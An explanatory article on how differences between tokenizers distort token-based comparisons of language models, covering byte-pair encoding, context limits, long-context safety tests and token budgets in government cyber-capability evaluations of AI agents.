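# Tokenizer differences in AI safety comparisons and compute budgets

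## What is a token, and how can the choice of tokenizer confound a comparison?

A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of a word, that a language model reads or writes as a unit. A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens, gives the model a number for each, and turns the numbers the model produces back into text. The fixed list of tokens a tokenizer can produce is its vocabulary. Developers build their own vocabularies, so the same text can contain different numbers of tokens for different models. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) counts 18 tokens in "A fox knows many things, but a hedgehog knows one big thing" with the tokenizer of Meta's first two Llama models, and 15 with that of Llama 3.

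Tokens are still the usual unit of length in work on language models. Developers state a model's context limit, the most text it can process at once, in tokens, and they charge by the token. AI safety researchers set a token budget, the number of tokens a model may use on one attempt at a task. They also use tokens to measure the length of a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to fulfil a request it should refuse) and of a model's reasoning before it answers. When researchers use token counts to compare models with different tokenizers, part of the difference they find can come from the tokenizers.

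### Byte-pair encoding by hand

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to translation systems, which had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and could not handle any others. This version starts from single characters plus a mark for the end of a word, written here as "·". It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, merges the most common pair into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants.

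Their toy example has four words: *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*. If each occurs once, five pairs occur twice (l+o, o+w, w+e, e+r and r+·) and every other pair occurs once. The example breaks the tie by merging r+· first. The algorithm recounts the pairs after each merge.

| Merge | low | lowest | newer | wider | Tokens in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | l o w · | l o w e s t · | n e w e r · | w i d e r · | 23 |
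| r + · | l o w · | l o w e s t · | n e w e r· | w i d e r· | 21 |
| l + o | lo w · | lo w e s t · | n e w e r· | w i d e r· | 19 |
| lo + w | low · | low e s t · | n e w e r· | w i d e r· | 17 |
| e + r· | low · | low e s t · | n e w er· | w i d er· | 15 |

No pair now occurs more than once. The vocabulary holds fifteen symbols: the eleven starting ones (ten letters and the end mark) and the four merged ones. To tokenize a new word, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. For example, *lower*, which was not among the four words, starts as l o w e r · and becomes two tokens, low and er·.

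Suppose a second developer uses the same four words but stops after two merges. That tokenizer cuts *lower* into four tokens, lo, w, e and r·. On this word, the compression ratio (characters per token) is 2.5 for the first tokenizer and 1.25 for the second. The tokenizer ratio *r* is the number of tokens one tokenizer produces for a text divided by the number another produces for the same text. Dividing the second tokenizer's count by the first's gives an *r* of 2 for *lower*, 6/5 or 1.2 for *lowest*, and 1 for *side*, which none of the merges affects. So *r* depends on the text as well as on the two tokenizers.

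Real tokenizers differ in the same way on a larger scale. GPT-2 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, Llama 3 has 128,000 and Google's Gemma 3 has 262,000, as Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, recount. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, did to the Llama 3 tokenizer roughly what stopping early does to the toy one. With 90% of its vocabulary disabled, it averaged 3.71 bytes of English per token instead of 4.57, which makes *r* about 1.23. (A byte is the unit in which computers store text; a plain English letter takes one.)

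Tokenizers also differ in how they build their vocabularies. According to *Between words and characters* (2021), a history of the subject, BPE merges the most common pair of tokens, while WordPiece merges the pair that most improves a simple language model's fit to the text. WordPiece then splits each word from left to right, always taking the longest token that fits. Unigram, which Kudo introduced in *Subword Regularization* (2018), starts with far too many candidate tokens and repeatedly drops those whose removal least harms the fit. Byte-level BPE starts from the 256 possible byte values rather than from characters, so it can encode any string in any script.

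The same text can have different token counts even with the same vocabulary. Kudo lists five ways to split "Hello World" using a single vocabulary, ranging from three tokens to six. A tokenizer therefore also needs a rule for choosing among possible splits, and usually another for dividing text at spaces, digits and punctuation before merging begins.

### Why the tokenizer is a confound

A confound is a factor that differs between the things compared and affects the result, so its effect can be mistaken for the effect under study. Schaeffer and Koyejo found one in earlier research on vocabulary size. Two measures of how well a model predicts text had a correlation of 0.989 across a set of models, and the earlier researchers took this as a sign that the measures agree. But the models ranged from 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and larger models do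 better on both measures. When Schaeffer and Koyejo removed the differences due to size, the correlation fell to 0.057.

The tokenizer can also confound a comparison between model families. Roberts and colleagues list one tokenizer for OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and a different one for Anthropic's from Claude 3 to Claude 4.5. Comparing a GPT model with a Claude model from that list therefore changes the tokenizer along with everything else, which affects any result counted or capped in tokens. Adding models does not help much if they come from few families. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026) compares nineteen models and finds that family predicts which of them behave alike, but the models fall into only seven tokenizer groups, too few by the study's own account to rule out a contribution from the tokenizer.

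A model's family name is only a rough guide to its tokenizer, and models that share a name may not give comparable token counts. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, Chen (2026) sent the same 30 texts to pairs of models through a commercial gateway and recorded the input token counts it returned. Providers add hidden formatting to each message, so two models with the same tokenizer may still differ by a fixed number of tokens. Chen therefore scored each pair by the share of texts on which the two counts differed by the pair's most common amount. A shared tokenizer with consistent formatting gives a score of 1. Two variants of Qwen3.8 scored 0.54, barely above a pair of unrelated models at 0.53, and two variants of DeepSeek V4 scored 0.43. Chen could not tell whether the tokenizer, the formatting or the route to the provider caused the low scores.

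How much the tokenizer confound matters depends on its size relative to the measured effect. In *OckBench*, Du, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared how many tokens models use to solve the same problems. To measure the tokenizer's influence, they ran several tokenizers over the complete output of a single model, and the totals differed by at most 10%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used about 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 at nearly equal accuracy, which is far too large a gap for tokenizers to explain. But GPT-5.4 used 3,177 tokens per problem and Gemini 3.1 Pro used 3,263. Tokenizer differences alone could easily produce that 3% gap, so it doesn't show which of the two is more concise.

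### Count, computation and behaviour

"The effect of the tokenizer" can mean three separate things, and they call for different remedies.

Tokenizers can confound a comparison by splitting the same text into different numbers of tokens. As Schaeffer and Koyejo point out, a text's length in tokens depends on the tokenizer, unlike its length in bytes. Anyone who has the text can undo this effect by recounting all of it with the same tokenizer.

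Another is computation. A model does a roughly fixed amount of work for each token, so a text in more tokens costs more to process. For training, Limisiewicz and colleagues use the approximation

C ≈ 6 · N · B / T

where C is the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), N the number of parameters, B the size of the text in bytes and T the average number of bytes per token. B/T is simply the number of tokens. If two models have the same N and one tokenizer produces 25% more tokens, training on the same text takes about 25% more computation. Counting again with an agreed tokenizer would be a mistake here, since it would hide work that the machine really did. Nor does an equal number of tokens mean equal work when the models differ in size: by this formula, a model with ten times the parameters spends ten times as much on each token.

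Last, the way a tokenizer cuts text may affect the trained model's behaviour, including how it spells, calculates or copes with typing errors. Kudo noted that a translation system handles two cuts of the same sentence as completely different inputs. Recounting cannot correct for this effect, which is also hard to measure on released models. *TokSuite* (2025), a project that trained models specifically to measure the tokenizer's effect, cautions that released models also differ in training data, architecture and scale. It adds that comparisons within a single family can be confounded too, since the smaller Qwen-3 models learned partly from the larger ones. A clean test needs models trained identically except for the tokenizer.

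### What a constant ratio changes

The effect on the count is simple enough to work out exactly. Suppose that tokenizer A cuts a text into *x* tokens and tokenizer B cuts it into *x′* = *rx*, with the same *r* for every text in the study. Suppose also that some result *y*, such as a success rate, follows a power law in A's tokens, *y* = *ax^b*. Substituting *x* = *x′/r* gives

*y* = *a* (*x′/r*)*^b* = (*a r^−b*) *x′^b*

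The factor *r* changes only the coefficient, not the exponent *b*. On logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line, and a change of tokenizer shifts it sideways by log *r* without changing its slope. The same substitution works for other relations.

| Relation in A's tokens | The same relation in B's tokens | What stays | What shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x₁/x₂*, two lengths for one model | *x₁/x₂* | the ratio | nothing |
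| *y* = *ax^b* | *y* = (*a r^−b*) *x′^b* | exponent *b* | coefficient |
| *y* = *a* + *b* log *x* | *y* = (*a* − *b* log *r*) + *b* log *x′* | slope *b* | intercept |
| *y* = *e^(−x/k)* | *y* = *e^(−x′/(rk))* | exponential form | decay length, from *k* to *rk* |

The choice of tokenizer therefore doesn't confound comparisons within one model as long as *r* is constant. If a model's reasoning doubles in length from one setting to another, it doubles under any tokenizer.

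Many results about language models are power laws. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls as a power of model size, of the amount of training data and of training computation. That loss is averaged per token, so changing the tokenizer rescales both axes of the graph. Rescaling the loss changes the coefficient again but not the exponent. *Unraveling the Mystery of Scaling Laws* (2024) found in experiments that tokenization has a big effect on the constants in these formulas but doesn't change their form.

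Limisiewicz and colleagues trained 988 models with an architecture that let them set the average bytes per token anywhere from 1 to 12 without changing the number of parameters. The best amount of training data, in bytes, grew as C^0.475 · T^0.479, where C is training compute and T is bytes per token. The exponent for compute was the same at every setting, and the tokenizer changed only the multiplier. The best number of tokens per parameter, however, depended on token length. With a budget of 10^20 FLOP, the best ratio was close to 60 bytes of text per parameter at every setting, which is 15 tokens per parameter when a token averages four bytes and 7.5 when it averages eight. A developer who applies the common rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter to a tokenizer with much longer tokens will therefore train on too much text for the size of the model.

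The amount of text that fits within a fixed token limit changes by the full factor of *r*. If *r* is 1.25, a limit of 100,000 tokens holds only as much text under tokenizer B as 80,000 tokens hold under A. The tokenizer can also create a gap between models. Suppose two agents would perform identically given the same amount of text, and each doubling of the budget raises their success rate by 10 percentage points. At equal token budgets, the agent with tokenizer B trails by 10 × log₂ 1.25, or 3.2 points, solely because its tokens hold less text. The size of the gap depends on the slope of the curve. Where success has levelled off, the same *r* produces no gap, so a comparison at one budget can show a difference that vanishes at a larger one.

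### When the ratio varies with the text

*r* varies with the text, although everything above assumes it is constant. For the toy tokenizers, it was 2, 1.2 and 1 on three short words. Among the ten real tokenizers that Roberts and colleagues measured, the extremes differ by about 20% to 50% on most kinds of text and by 100% on strings of digits and on emoji. If the kind of text changes along the horizontal axis of a graph, switching tokenizers shifts the points by different amounts and bends the line.

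Suppose that the short prompts in a study are ordinary prose, for which *r* is 1.1, and that the long ones are half prose and half digits, with an *r* of 2 for the digits. A prompt of 1,000 tokens under A becomes 1,100 under B, and one of 100,000 becomes 155,000, so a hundredfold range under A is a 141-fold range under B. If the result grew tenfold over that range, its exponent is 0.5 in A's tokens and 0.47 in B's. In general, if *r* grows with length *x* as *x^d*, an exponent of *b* in A's tokens becomes *b*/(1 + *d*) in B's. The distortion is modest in this example, but two researchers with different tokenizers could report different exponents for identical behaviour, which would not happen if *r* were constant.

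Hidden formatting also distorts comparisons between texts of different lengths. If a provider adds 200 tokens to every request, a 100-token text is counted as 300 tokens and a 10,000-token text as 10,200, so a hundredfold difference shrinks to 34-fold. Nearly all of the distortion is in the counts for short texts, and subtracting the overhead corrects it if the overhead is stable.

Token counts can also confound comparisons within a single model. For most of the models that Roberts and colleagues tested, the compression ratio varies almost tenfold, from emoji (lowest) to essays or program code (highest). A thousand tokens of emoji and a thousand tokens of prose are the same length to the model but contain very different amounts of text. An experimenter who pads one prompt with symbols and another with sentences to reach the same token count has therefore not matched their character counts.

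## How much do tokenizers differ on the same text, and what does that do to context limits?

Roberts and colleagues compared ten tokenizers from models available in late 2025, including Claude 3 to 4.5, GPT-4o to GPT-5, Gemini 2 and 2.5, Grok 3 and 4, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Llama 4 and Qwen. They drew 50 samples of at least 1,000 characters from each of eight kinds of text and averaged each tokenizer's compression ratio over the samples. They counted each Chinese character or English letter as one character, regardless of how many bytes it took.

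The best and worst ratios differed by about 20% to 50% on essays, technical papers, Python code, web pages, financial tables and random identifiers made of letters and digits. The 100% gaps were on emoji and the digits of π. A tokenizer that gives each digit its own token needs twice as many tokens as one with a token for every pair of digits, so digits can easily produce a gap of that size.

These gaps are between the most extreme tokenizers, and two picked at random will usually be closer. The ratios for digits, identifiers and emoji varied less from sample to sample than those for prose and code, which draw on a larger pool of tokens. Estimating the tokenizer ratio *r* for prose therefore requires more than one short passage.

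Compression ratios also vary within English. The ratio was about 25% higher for essays than for technical papers, so a fixed number of tokens holds about 25% more essay text than technical text. When Roberts and colleagues replaced random characters in an essay, the ratio fell exponentially as the number of replacements grew. A prompt full of typing errors or deliberate misspellings therefore takes more tokens than a clean prompt of the same length.

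### The rule that a token is 0.75 words

A common rule of thumb equates one token with four characters or 0.75 words of English. Roberts and colleagues tested the 0.75 figure on the 10,000 most frequent English words. Claude and Gemini averaged well above 0.75 words per token over the first 5,000 words and fell to about 0.75 only near the end of the list. DeepSeek and Mistral averaged closer to 0.6 over the whole list. On 10,000 words drawn at random from a dictionary database, the averages were 0.35 to 0.45.

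The rule gives 1,000 tokens for 750 words. The true count is 1,250 at 0.6 words per token and 1,875 at 0.4. The dictionary figure overstates the error for ordinary prose, because running text repeats common words far more often than rare ones. It is a better guide for text full of chemical names or legal terms.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Pricing* page gave the rule that a token is roughly four characters or 0.75 words. That version already listed models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, with a newer tokenizer that the rule doesn't fit. The later version gives no such figure and says the token count depends on the tokenizer, the language and the type of content.

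### The new Claude tokenizer

Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer to its general customers with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. According to the announcement, the same input produces roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the type of content. The price per token stayed the same, and *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* (Summerville) found that costs rose by 12% to 27% for most of the usage it examined.

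Independent counts soon exceeded the stated range. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, Willison (2026) ran the Opus 4.7 system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) through Anthropic's token-counting service. The prompt came to 7,335 tokens for Opus 4.7 and 5,039 for Opus 4.6, a ratio of 1.46. The ratio for a 30-page PDF was only 1.08.

Playcode, which makes an AI website builder, made a larger set of counts in July 2026. Its *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT* compares the old and new Claude tokenizers on identical files, again with Anthropic's counting service. In the table below, the rows for the PDF and the Opus 4.7 system prompt are from Willison, the tool definition row is from Anthropic's price list, and the other rows are from Playcode.

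| Text | Old tokenizer | New tokenizer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-page PDF | 56,482 | 60,934 | 1.08 |
| HTML page | 1,131 | 1,302 | 1.15 |
| Python file | 831 | 1,022 | 1.23 |
| Definition of a text-editing tool | 745 | 974 | 1.31 |
| TypeScript file | 898 | 1,178 | 1.31 |
| English prose | 476 | 636 | 1.34 |
| Playcode's agent system prompt | 10,761 | 14,953 | 1.39 |
| Opus 4.7 system prompt | 5,039 | 7,335 | 1.46 |

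Most rows are based on a single file, so the second decimal place means little. But the two highest ratios, both above 1.35, are for system prompts. An agent's system prompt goes into every request, so token counts in agent safety tests may increase by more than the range Anthropic gives.

Token counts differ between these models for reasons other than the tokenizer, too. A large screenshot took three times as many tokens on Opus 4.7 as on Opus 4.6, which Willison attributed to the newer model accepting higher-resolution images. A small image took almost the same number on both. Anthropic also warned that Opus 4.7 thinks more at higher effort settings, which lengthens its output under any tokenizer.

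Hidden text can also change between models. According to Anthropic, the instructions that its service adds when a developer supplies tools take 497 tokens on Opus 4.6, 675 on Opus 4.7 and 290 on Opus 4.8. The last two models share a tokenizer, so the drop from 675 to 290 must come from a change in the instructions. Estimating *r* from total request sizes would give the wrong value in all of these cases. Counting the same plain text on both models avoids this error.

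### Which models use which tokenizer

According to the price list, "Claude 4.7 and later models" and Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, use the new tokenizer, which typically produces about 30% more tokens for the same text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models use the old one. The models with the new tokenizer therefore include Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5 and 5.5, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 on. Anthropic's *Migration guide* confirms that Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview use the same tokenizer.

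The wording also covers Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes the move from Fable 5.1 as mostly drop-in, and none of the four breaking changes it lists for that move involves tokenization.

For other developers' models, Playcode counted one TypeScript file of 2,888 characters.

| Tokenizer | Tokens | Characters per token | Ratio to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
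| GPT-5.1, 5.5 and 5.6 Sol | 681 | 4.24 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4.5 | 718 | 4.02 | 1.05 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 788 | 3.66 | 1.16 |
| Claude, old | 898 | 3.22 | 1.32 |
| Claude, new | 1,178 | 2.45 | 1.73 |

Playcode used OpenAI's published tokenizer for the GPT count and checked it against live requests to all three GPT models, which matched exactly. The file is only one sample of one programming language, and on English prose the ratio between the new Claude tokenizer and GPT's was smaller, about 1.4. Still, 1.73 is outside the range that Roberts and colleagues found for program code, because Claude's tokenizer has changed since then. The old one, which they tested, gives 1.32. Their ranges predate Opus 4.7, so they understate current differences in comparisons that include a new Claude model.

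The gaps in English are smaller among open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. In *TokLens*, Chiu (2026) ran 24 tokenizers over Wikipedia articles, including those of models as recent as Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3. The results ranged from 4.3 characters per token for Llama 2 to 5.2 for Gemma 2. That is a difference of 21%, although Gemma 2's vocabulary is eight times as large (256,000 tokens versus 32,000).

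### Differences between languages

In 2023, two groups showed that the same content takes more tokens in some languages than in others. Petrov and colleagues defined the token premium as the number of tokens a text takes in one language divided by the number its translation takes in a reference language, usually English. According to Chiu, Ahia and colleagues found that customers who pay by the token could pay 2 to 15 times as much for the same use of a model in languages other than English.

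One obvious explanation was unequal training data. Developers build a multilingual tokenizer from a mixture of languages, and a language with a small share of the mixture gets few tokens of its own. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by training about 7,000 single-language tokenizers across 97 languages. They used the same amount of text (300 megabytes) and the same range of vocabulary sizes for each language, then counted tokens on the same collection of texts translated into all 97 languages.

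Large differences remained, so unequal shares of data can't be the whole cause. Consistent with this, Roberts and colleagues compared translations of the same essays in commercial tokenizers and found no significant correlation between the compression ratio and how common a language is in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that developers often use for training.

Arnett and colleagues looked for other causes and found that the best single predictor of a language's token count was the overlap between its tokenizer's training text and the test text, which accounted for 24% of the variation. The length of the tokens in use accounted for 17% and the proportion of spaces for 16%. Because the three predictors are correlated, together they accounted for only 30%.

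A predictor need not be a cause, so they also changed each factor directly:

- **Training text.** For seven languages with very high token counts, they retrained the tokenizers on translated text that matched English in content. Token counts changed by only about 1%, so the best predictor turned out to be a weak remedy.
- **Vocabulary size.** A larger vocabulary lowered the counts in general but didn't significantly narrow the differences. Giving each language a different vocabulary size, chosen to reach the same target count, cut the variance by about 85%.
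- **Spaces.** Most tokenizers cut text at spaces before they start merging, so no token can span two words. This affects languages differently, because some put many more spaces into the same content than others. Tokenizers that could merge across spaces used fewer tokens and differed less between languages at every vocabulary size.

Some differences persisted after these changes because languages need different numbers of characters to express the same thing, and because the standard text encoding uses more bytes per character for some scripts. Counting bytes doesn't remove these differences either. Petrov and colleagues found that Burmese takes 3.5 times as many bytes as English for the same content, and Shan 3.9 times as many.

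The choice of measure can also create a difference. Tokens per word is a poor way to compare languages, since Inuktitut can express "They wanted to catch a walrus" in a single word. Chiu reports that GPT-2 uses 56 times as many tokens per word in Japanese as in English, but Japanese doesn't put spaces between words, so each "word" in that count is a long run of text.

Another of Chiu's figures, that GPT-2 uses 14.9 times as many tokens per character in Russian as in English, can't be right as stated. GPT-2 never needs more than one token per byte, and a Russian letter takes two bytes, so the ratio can't be much above 10. Something other than the tokenizer, perhaps a longer Russian sample, must have raised it. The translated texts that Arnett and colleagues used avoid this problem because they hold the content constant, but they are all translations from English, which may favour some languages.

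If a language has a token premium of 2 over English, a model's context limit holds half as much content in that language as in English. Most other languages also fit less content than English within the limit, because English has one of the lowest token counts of the 97 languages. A researcher who translates a long safety test into one of these languages and keeps its length in tokens the same will cut some of its content.

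### Converting context limits

Roberts and colleagues convert a stated context limit into a length of text in two steps. If *L* is the limit in the model's own tokens and *c* is the model's compression ratio for a certain kind of text, the limit in characters is

*L*_chars = *L* · *c*

Dividing by the compression ratio of an agreed tokenizer on an agreed kind of text gives the limit in a common unit. They chose the Llama 3 tokenizer on English essays:

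*L*_ref = *L* · *c* / *c*_Llama 3, essays

They describe the choice of reference as arbitrary. Any other reference would rescale every model's limit by the same factor and leave their order unchanged. The result is a measure of length that matches Llama 3's actual token count only when the text is an essay. A string of emoji with the same number of characters would take many more tokens.

Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a limit of 1 million tokens for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It gives the equivalent as about 750,000 words or 3.4 million characters for Opus 4.6, and about 555,000 words or 2.5 million characters for Opus 4.7. The Opus 4.6 word count matches the rule of 0.75 words per token, while the Opus 4.7 count works out to 0.555. Opus 4.7 therefore holds about 26% less text than Opus 4.6 within the same token limit.

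Suppose an evaluator wants a model to read 3 million characters of company email and report any sign of fraud. On Opus 4.6 the emails take about 882,000 tokens, which leaves 118,000 of the 1-million-token context for everything else. On Opus 4.7 they take 1.2 million tokens and don't fit. The evaluator has to drop at least half a million characters for Opus 4.7, so the two models no longer read the same evidence.

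The text itself has even less room than the context limit suggests. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that the limit also covers the system prompt, tool definitions, tool results, and the model's reasoning and answer. On recent Claude models, reasoning from earlier turns stays in the conversation by default and also takes up room.

The next table shows how much text 1 million tokens would hold with several tokenizers. The reference uses the 4.57 bytes of English per token that Limisiewicz and colleagues measured for Llama 3, treating one byte as one character. The TypeScript rows use Playcode's file and assume a limit of 1 million tokens, whatever the model's actual limit.

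| Text | Tokenizer | Millions of characters | Llama 3 English tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's general estimate | Claude, old | 3.40 | 744,000 |
| Anthropic's general estimate | Claude, new | 2.50 | 547,000 |
| TypeScript | GPT-5 | 4.24 | 928,000 |
| TypeScript | Gemini 3 Flash | 3.66 | 802,000 |
| TypeScript | Claude, old | 3.22 | 704,000 |
| TypeScript | Claude, new | 2.45 | 536,000 |

Every figure in the last column is below 1 million. Roberts and colleagues also found in their own measurements that the converted limit was far below the stated one for almost every kind of text. This is partly because tokenizers compress essays better than most other text, so most other text comes out shorter when measured in essay tokens.

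Growth in context limits can be misleading for the same reason. Haiku 4.5 has a limit of 200,000 tokens, or about 680,000 characters by Anthropic's estimate. A later version of Anthropic's *Models overview* gives Haiku 5.5 a limit of 1 million tokens, or about 2.5 million characters at the rate for the new tokenizer. The limit grew fivefold in tokens but only about 3.7-fold in characters. Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 all have the new tokenizer and a limit of 1 million tokens, so their limits can be compared directly.

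### Safety tests at a fixed token depth

Needle-in-a-haystack tests hide a short passage in a long filler text and check whether the model finds it. A safety researcher might use the same design to see whether a monitoring model notices one harmful action in an agent's long activity log, or whether a model obeys a malicious instruction buried in a document. Researchers often set the depth of the passage in tokens. In an earlier study of such tests, Roberts, Han and Albanie found that tokenizer differences made the lengths inconsistent, though only for the abstract strings of letters and digits common in these experiments.

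By Anthropic's estimates, a passage at a depth of 500,000 tokens comes after 1.7 million characters on Opus 4.6 and after 1.25 million on Opus 4.7. If the filler is an activity log, the monitor on Opus 4.7 reads 450,000 fewer characters before the passage, with fewer innocent actions to confuse with the harmful one. If the researcher instead gives both models the same file, with the passage after 1.7 million characters, the depth is 500,000 tokens for Opus 4.6 and 680,000 for Opus 4.7.

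Testing models at equal token depths and testing them on the same file measure different things, and the results can disagree. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the number of tokens grows. Suppose both models become unreliable at 600,000 tokens. They would perform alike at equal token depths, but on the same file only Opus 4.7 would reach that threshold and miss the passage.

Comparing models at equal token depth is better for studying how they handle long sequences. Someone choosing a monitor for real logs needs to compare models on the same file, because the logs will have the same number of characters whichever model reads them. Publishing the depth in both tokens and characters would let readers make either comparison. Researchers face the same choice when testing jailbreaks that depend on very long prompts.

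Giving depth as a percentage is safer, but only if the filler is uniform. The midpoint of a long essay is close to 50% depth under any tokenizer. Suppose instead that the filler is prose before the hidden passage and digits after it, with equal numbers of tokens on each side under tokenizer A. If *r* is 1.1 for the prose and 2 for the digits, tokenizer B produces 1.1 tokens before the passage for every 2 after it. The passage is then 50% of the way through for model A and 35% for model B.

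The context limit can also produce a false result. If the input alone is too long, Anthropic's service rejects the request with an error. Testing software that counts every unanswered request as a failure would then record that Opus 4.7 missed a passage it never received. These false failures are most likely at the greatest depths, where a test is meant to be hardest, so they would look just like a decline in the model's ability to read long texts.

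## Does an equal token budget give two AI agents an equal chance?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the result, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. To find out whether a model could help with a serious attack, testers give agents tasks like breaking into a simulated company network. An agent could keep trying indefinitely, so testers set a token budget, and an agent that uses it up before finishing fails the attempt.

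Two agents with equal token budgets can't process the same amount of text if their tokenizers differ. Judging by published results, this usually lowers the disadvantaged agent's success rate by a few percentage points at most. That is small compared with the difference between generations of models, but it can reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores.

### What counts towards the budget

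*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) is a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It counts all of the tested model's input, output and reasoning tokens, but not those of a second model that graded some of the answers.

Input makes up most of the token total because the model usually receives the whole conversation again on every turn. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, an agent uses an estimated 473,000 tokens in 50 turns and 16 million in 250 turns, which is about 34 times as many tokens for five times as many turns.

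Testers can also limit an agent's turns, time or spending, but they often don't publish their limits. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 papers, leaderboards and company announcements with results on the same benchmarks and found that 42 gave no token budget and 57 gave no turn limit. Nobody can work out how much the tokenizer affected a score without knowing the limit.

### AISI's tests

AISI tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on two ranges. One, called The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert an estimated 14 hours (AISI has since revised this to about 20). The other is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

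With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of the corporate attack and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. Each doubling of the budget added about the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. The best single run completed 22 steps. On the industrial range, even the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

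AISI also estimates time horizons from a suite of narrower cyber tasks. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* capped models at 2.5 million tokens per task and found that the horizon of the best models doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. AISI accepts that the cap understates what models can do. It keeps the cap so that results are comparable over time, and because without it models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

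Larger budgets change the estimates a lot. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and the security company Irregular allowed 1,000 turns on its own tasks. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the horizon of the best current models is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, and that the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

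McFadyen and colleagues extended this work to seven benchmarks and up to 12 models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI. They ran six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. For the two cyber benchmarks, they reused AISI's earlier results from an overlapping set of models. Token caps ranged from 5 million for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, to 100 million for The Last Ones.

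On the five main benchmarks, each model made ten attempts at every task. In half of them the agent learned whether each answer was correct, and it could submit up to 999 answers. Whenever a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, a summary written by the model replaced the earlier turns (context compaction).

They recommend comparing generations of models at a wide range of matched budgets. They call these compute budgets but measure them in tokens, so matching them does not equalize the amount of text or computation. The study lists four limitations: it used a single agent design, its methods for using extra tokens were simple, it had only 12 mathematics tasks, and it relied on a model to spot repeated answers. Neither this list nor the appendices mention the tokenizer.

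The omission does little harm to most of their results. The main experiment covers two series of models, Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, and as far as published counts show, each series kept the same tokenizer throughout. The exception is Claude Mythos Preview, which appears only in the cyber results and uses Anthropic's newer tokenizer, which typically produces about 30% more tokens for the same text. Its budget of 50 million tokens therefore covered about as much text as 38 million tokens did for Opus 4.6, so the comparison, if anything, understates its advantage.

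Their finding about efficiency is more vulnerable to tokenizer differences. In the fitted trend for SWE-Bench Pro, the newest model uses about 19% fewer output tokens than the oldest to solve a task. But the six models alternate between the two companies, and the Claude model is the older one in each pair. The older Claude tokenizer produced 1.32 times as many tokens as GPT's on Playcode's TypeScript file, and about 1.05 times as many on English prose. If only the tokenizers differed, a straight line fitted to these six models would still fall by 2% to 9% from the oldest to the newest. Part of the 19% may therefore come from the tokenizers. The 33% fall on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, is harder to explain by tokenizer differences.

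### How much success the tokenizer costs

On AISI's cyber tasks, success rises by roughly the same number of percentage points, *g*, with every doubling of the budget. As in the earlier example of two otherwise identical agents, the one with the less economical tokenizer then trails at equal budgets by

loss = *g* · log₂ *r*

If *r* = 1.35, the top of Anthropic's stated range for its new tokenizer, the agent is log₂ *r* ≈ 0.43 doublings behind.

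AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings of the budget, so *g* is 5.4 percentage points and the tokenizer lowers the success rate by 2.3 points. The other rows of the table apply the same calculation to the average gains that McFadyen and colleagues measured between a typical published budget and their own cap.

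| Benchmark | Budget range (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per doubling | Loss at *r* = 1.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks, AISI's example | 2M to 50M | 25 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1M to 10M | 11.7 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5M | 11.9 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
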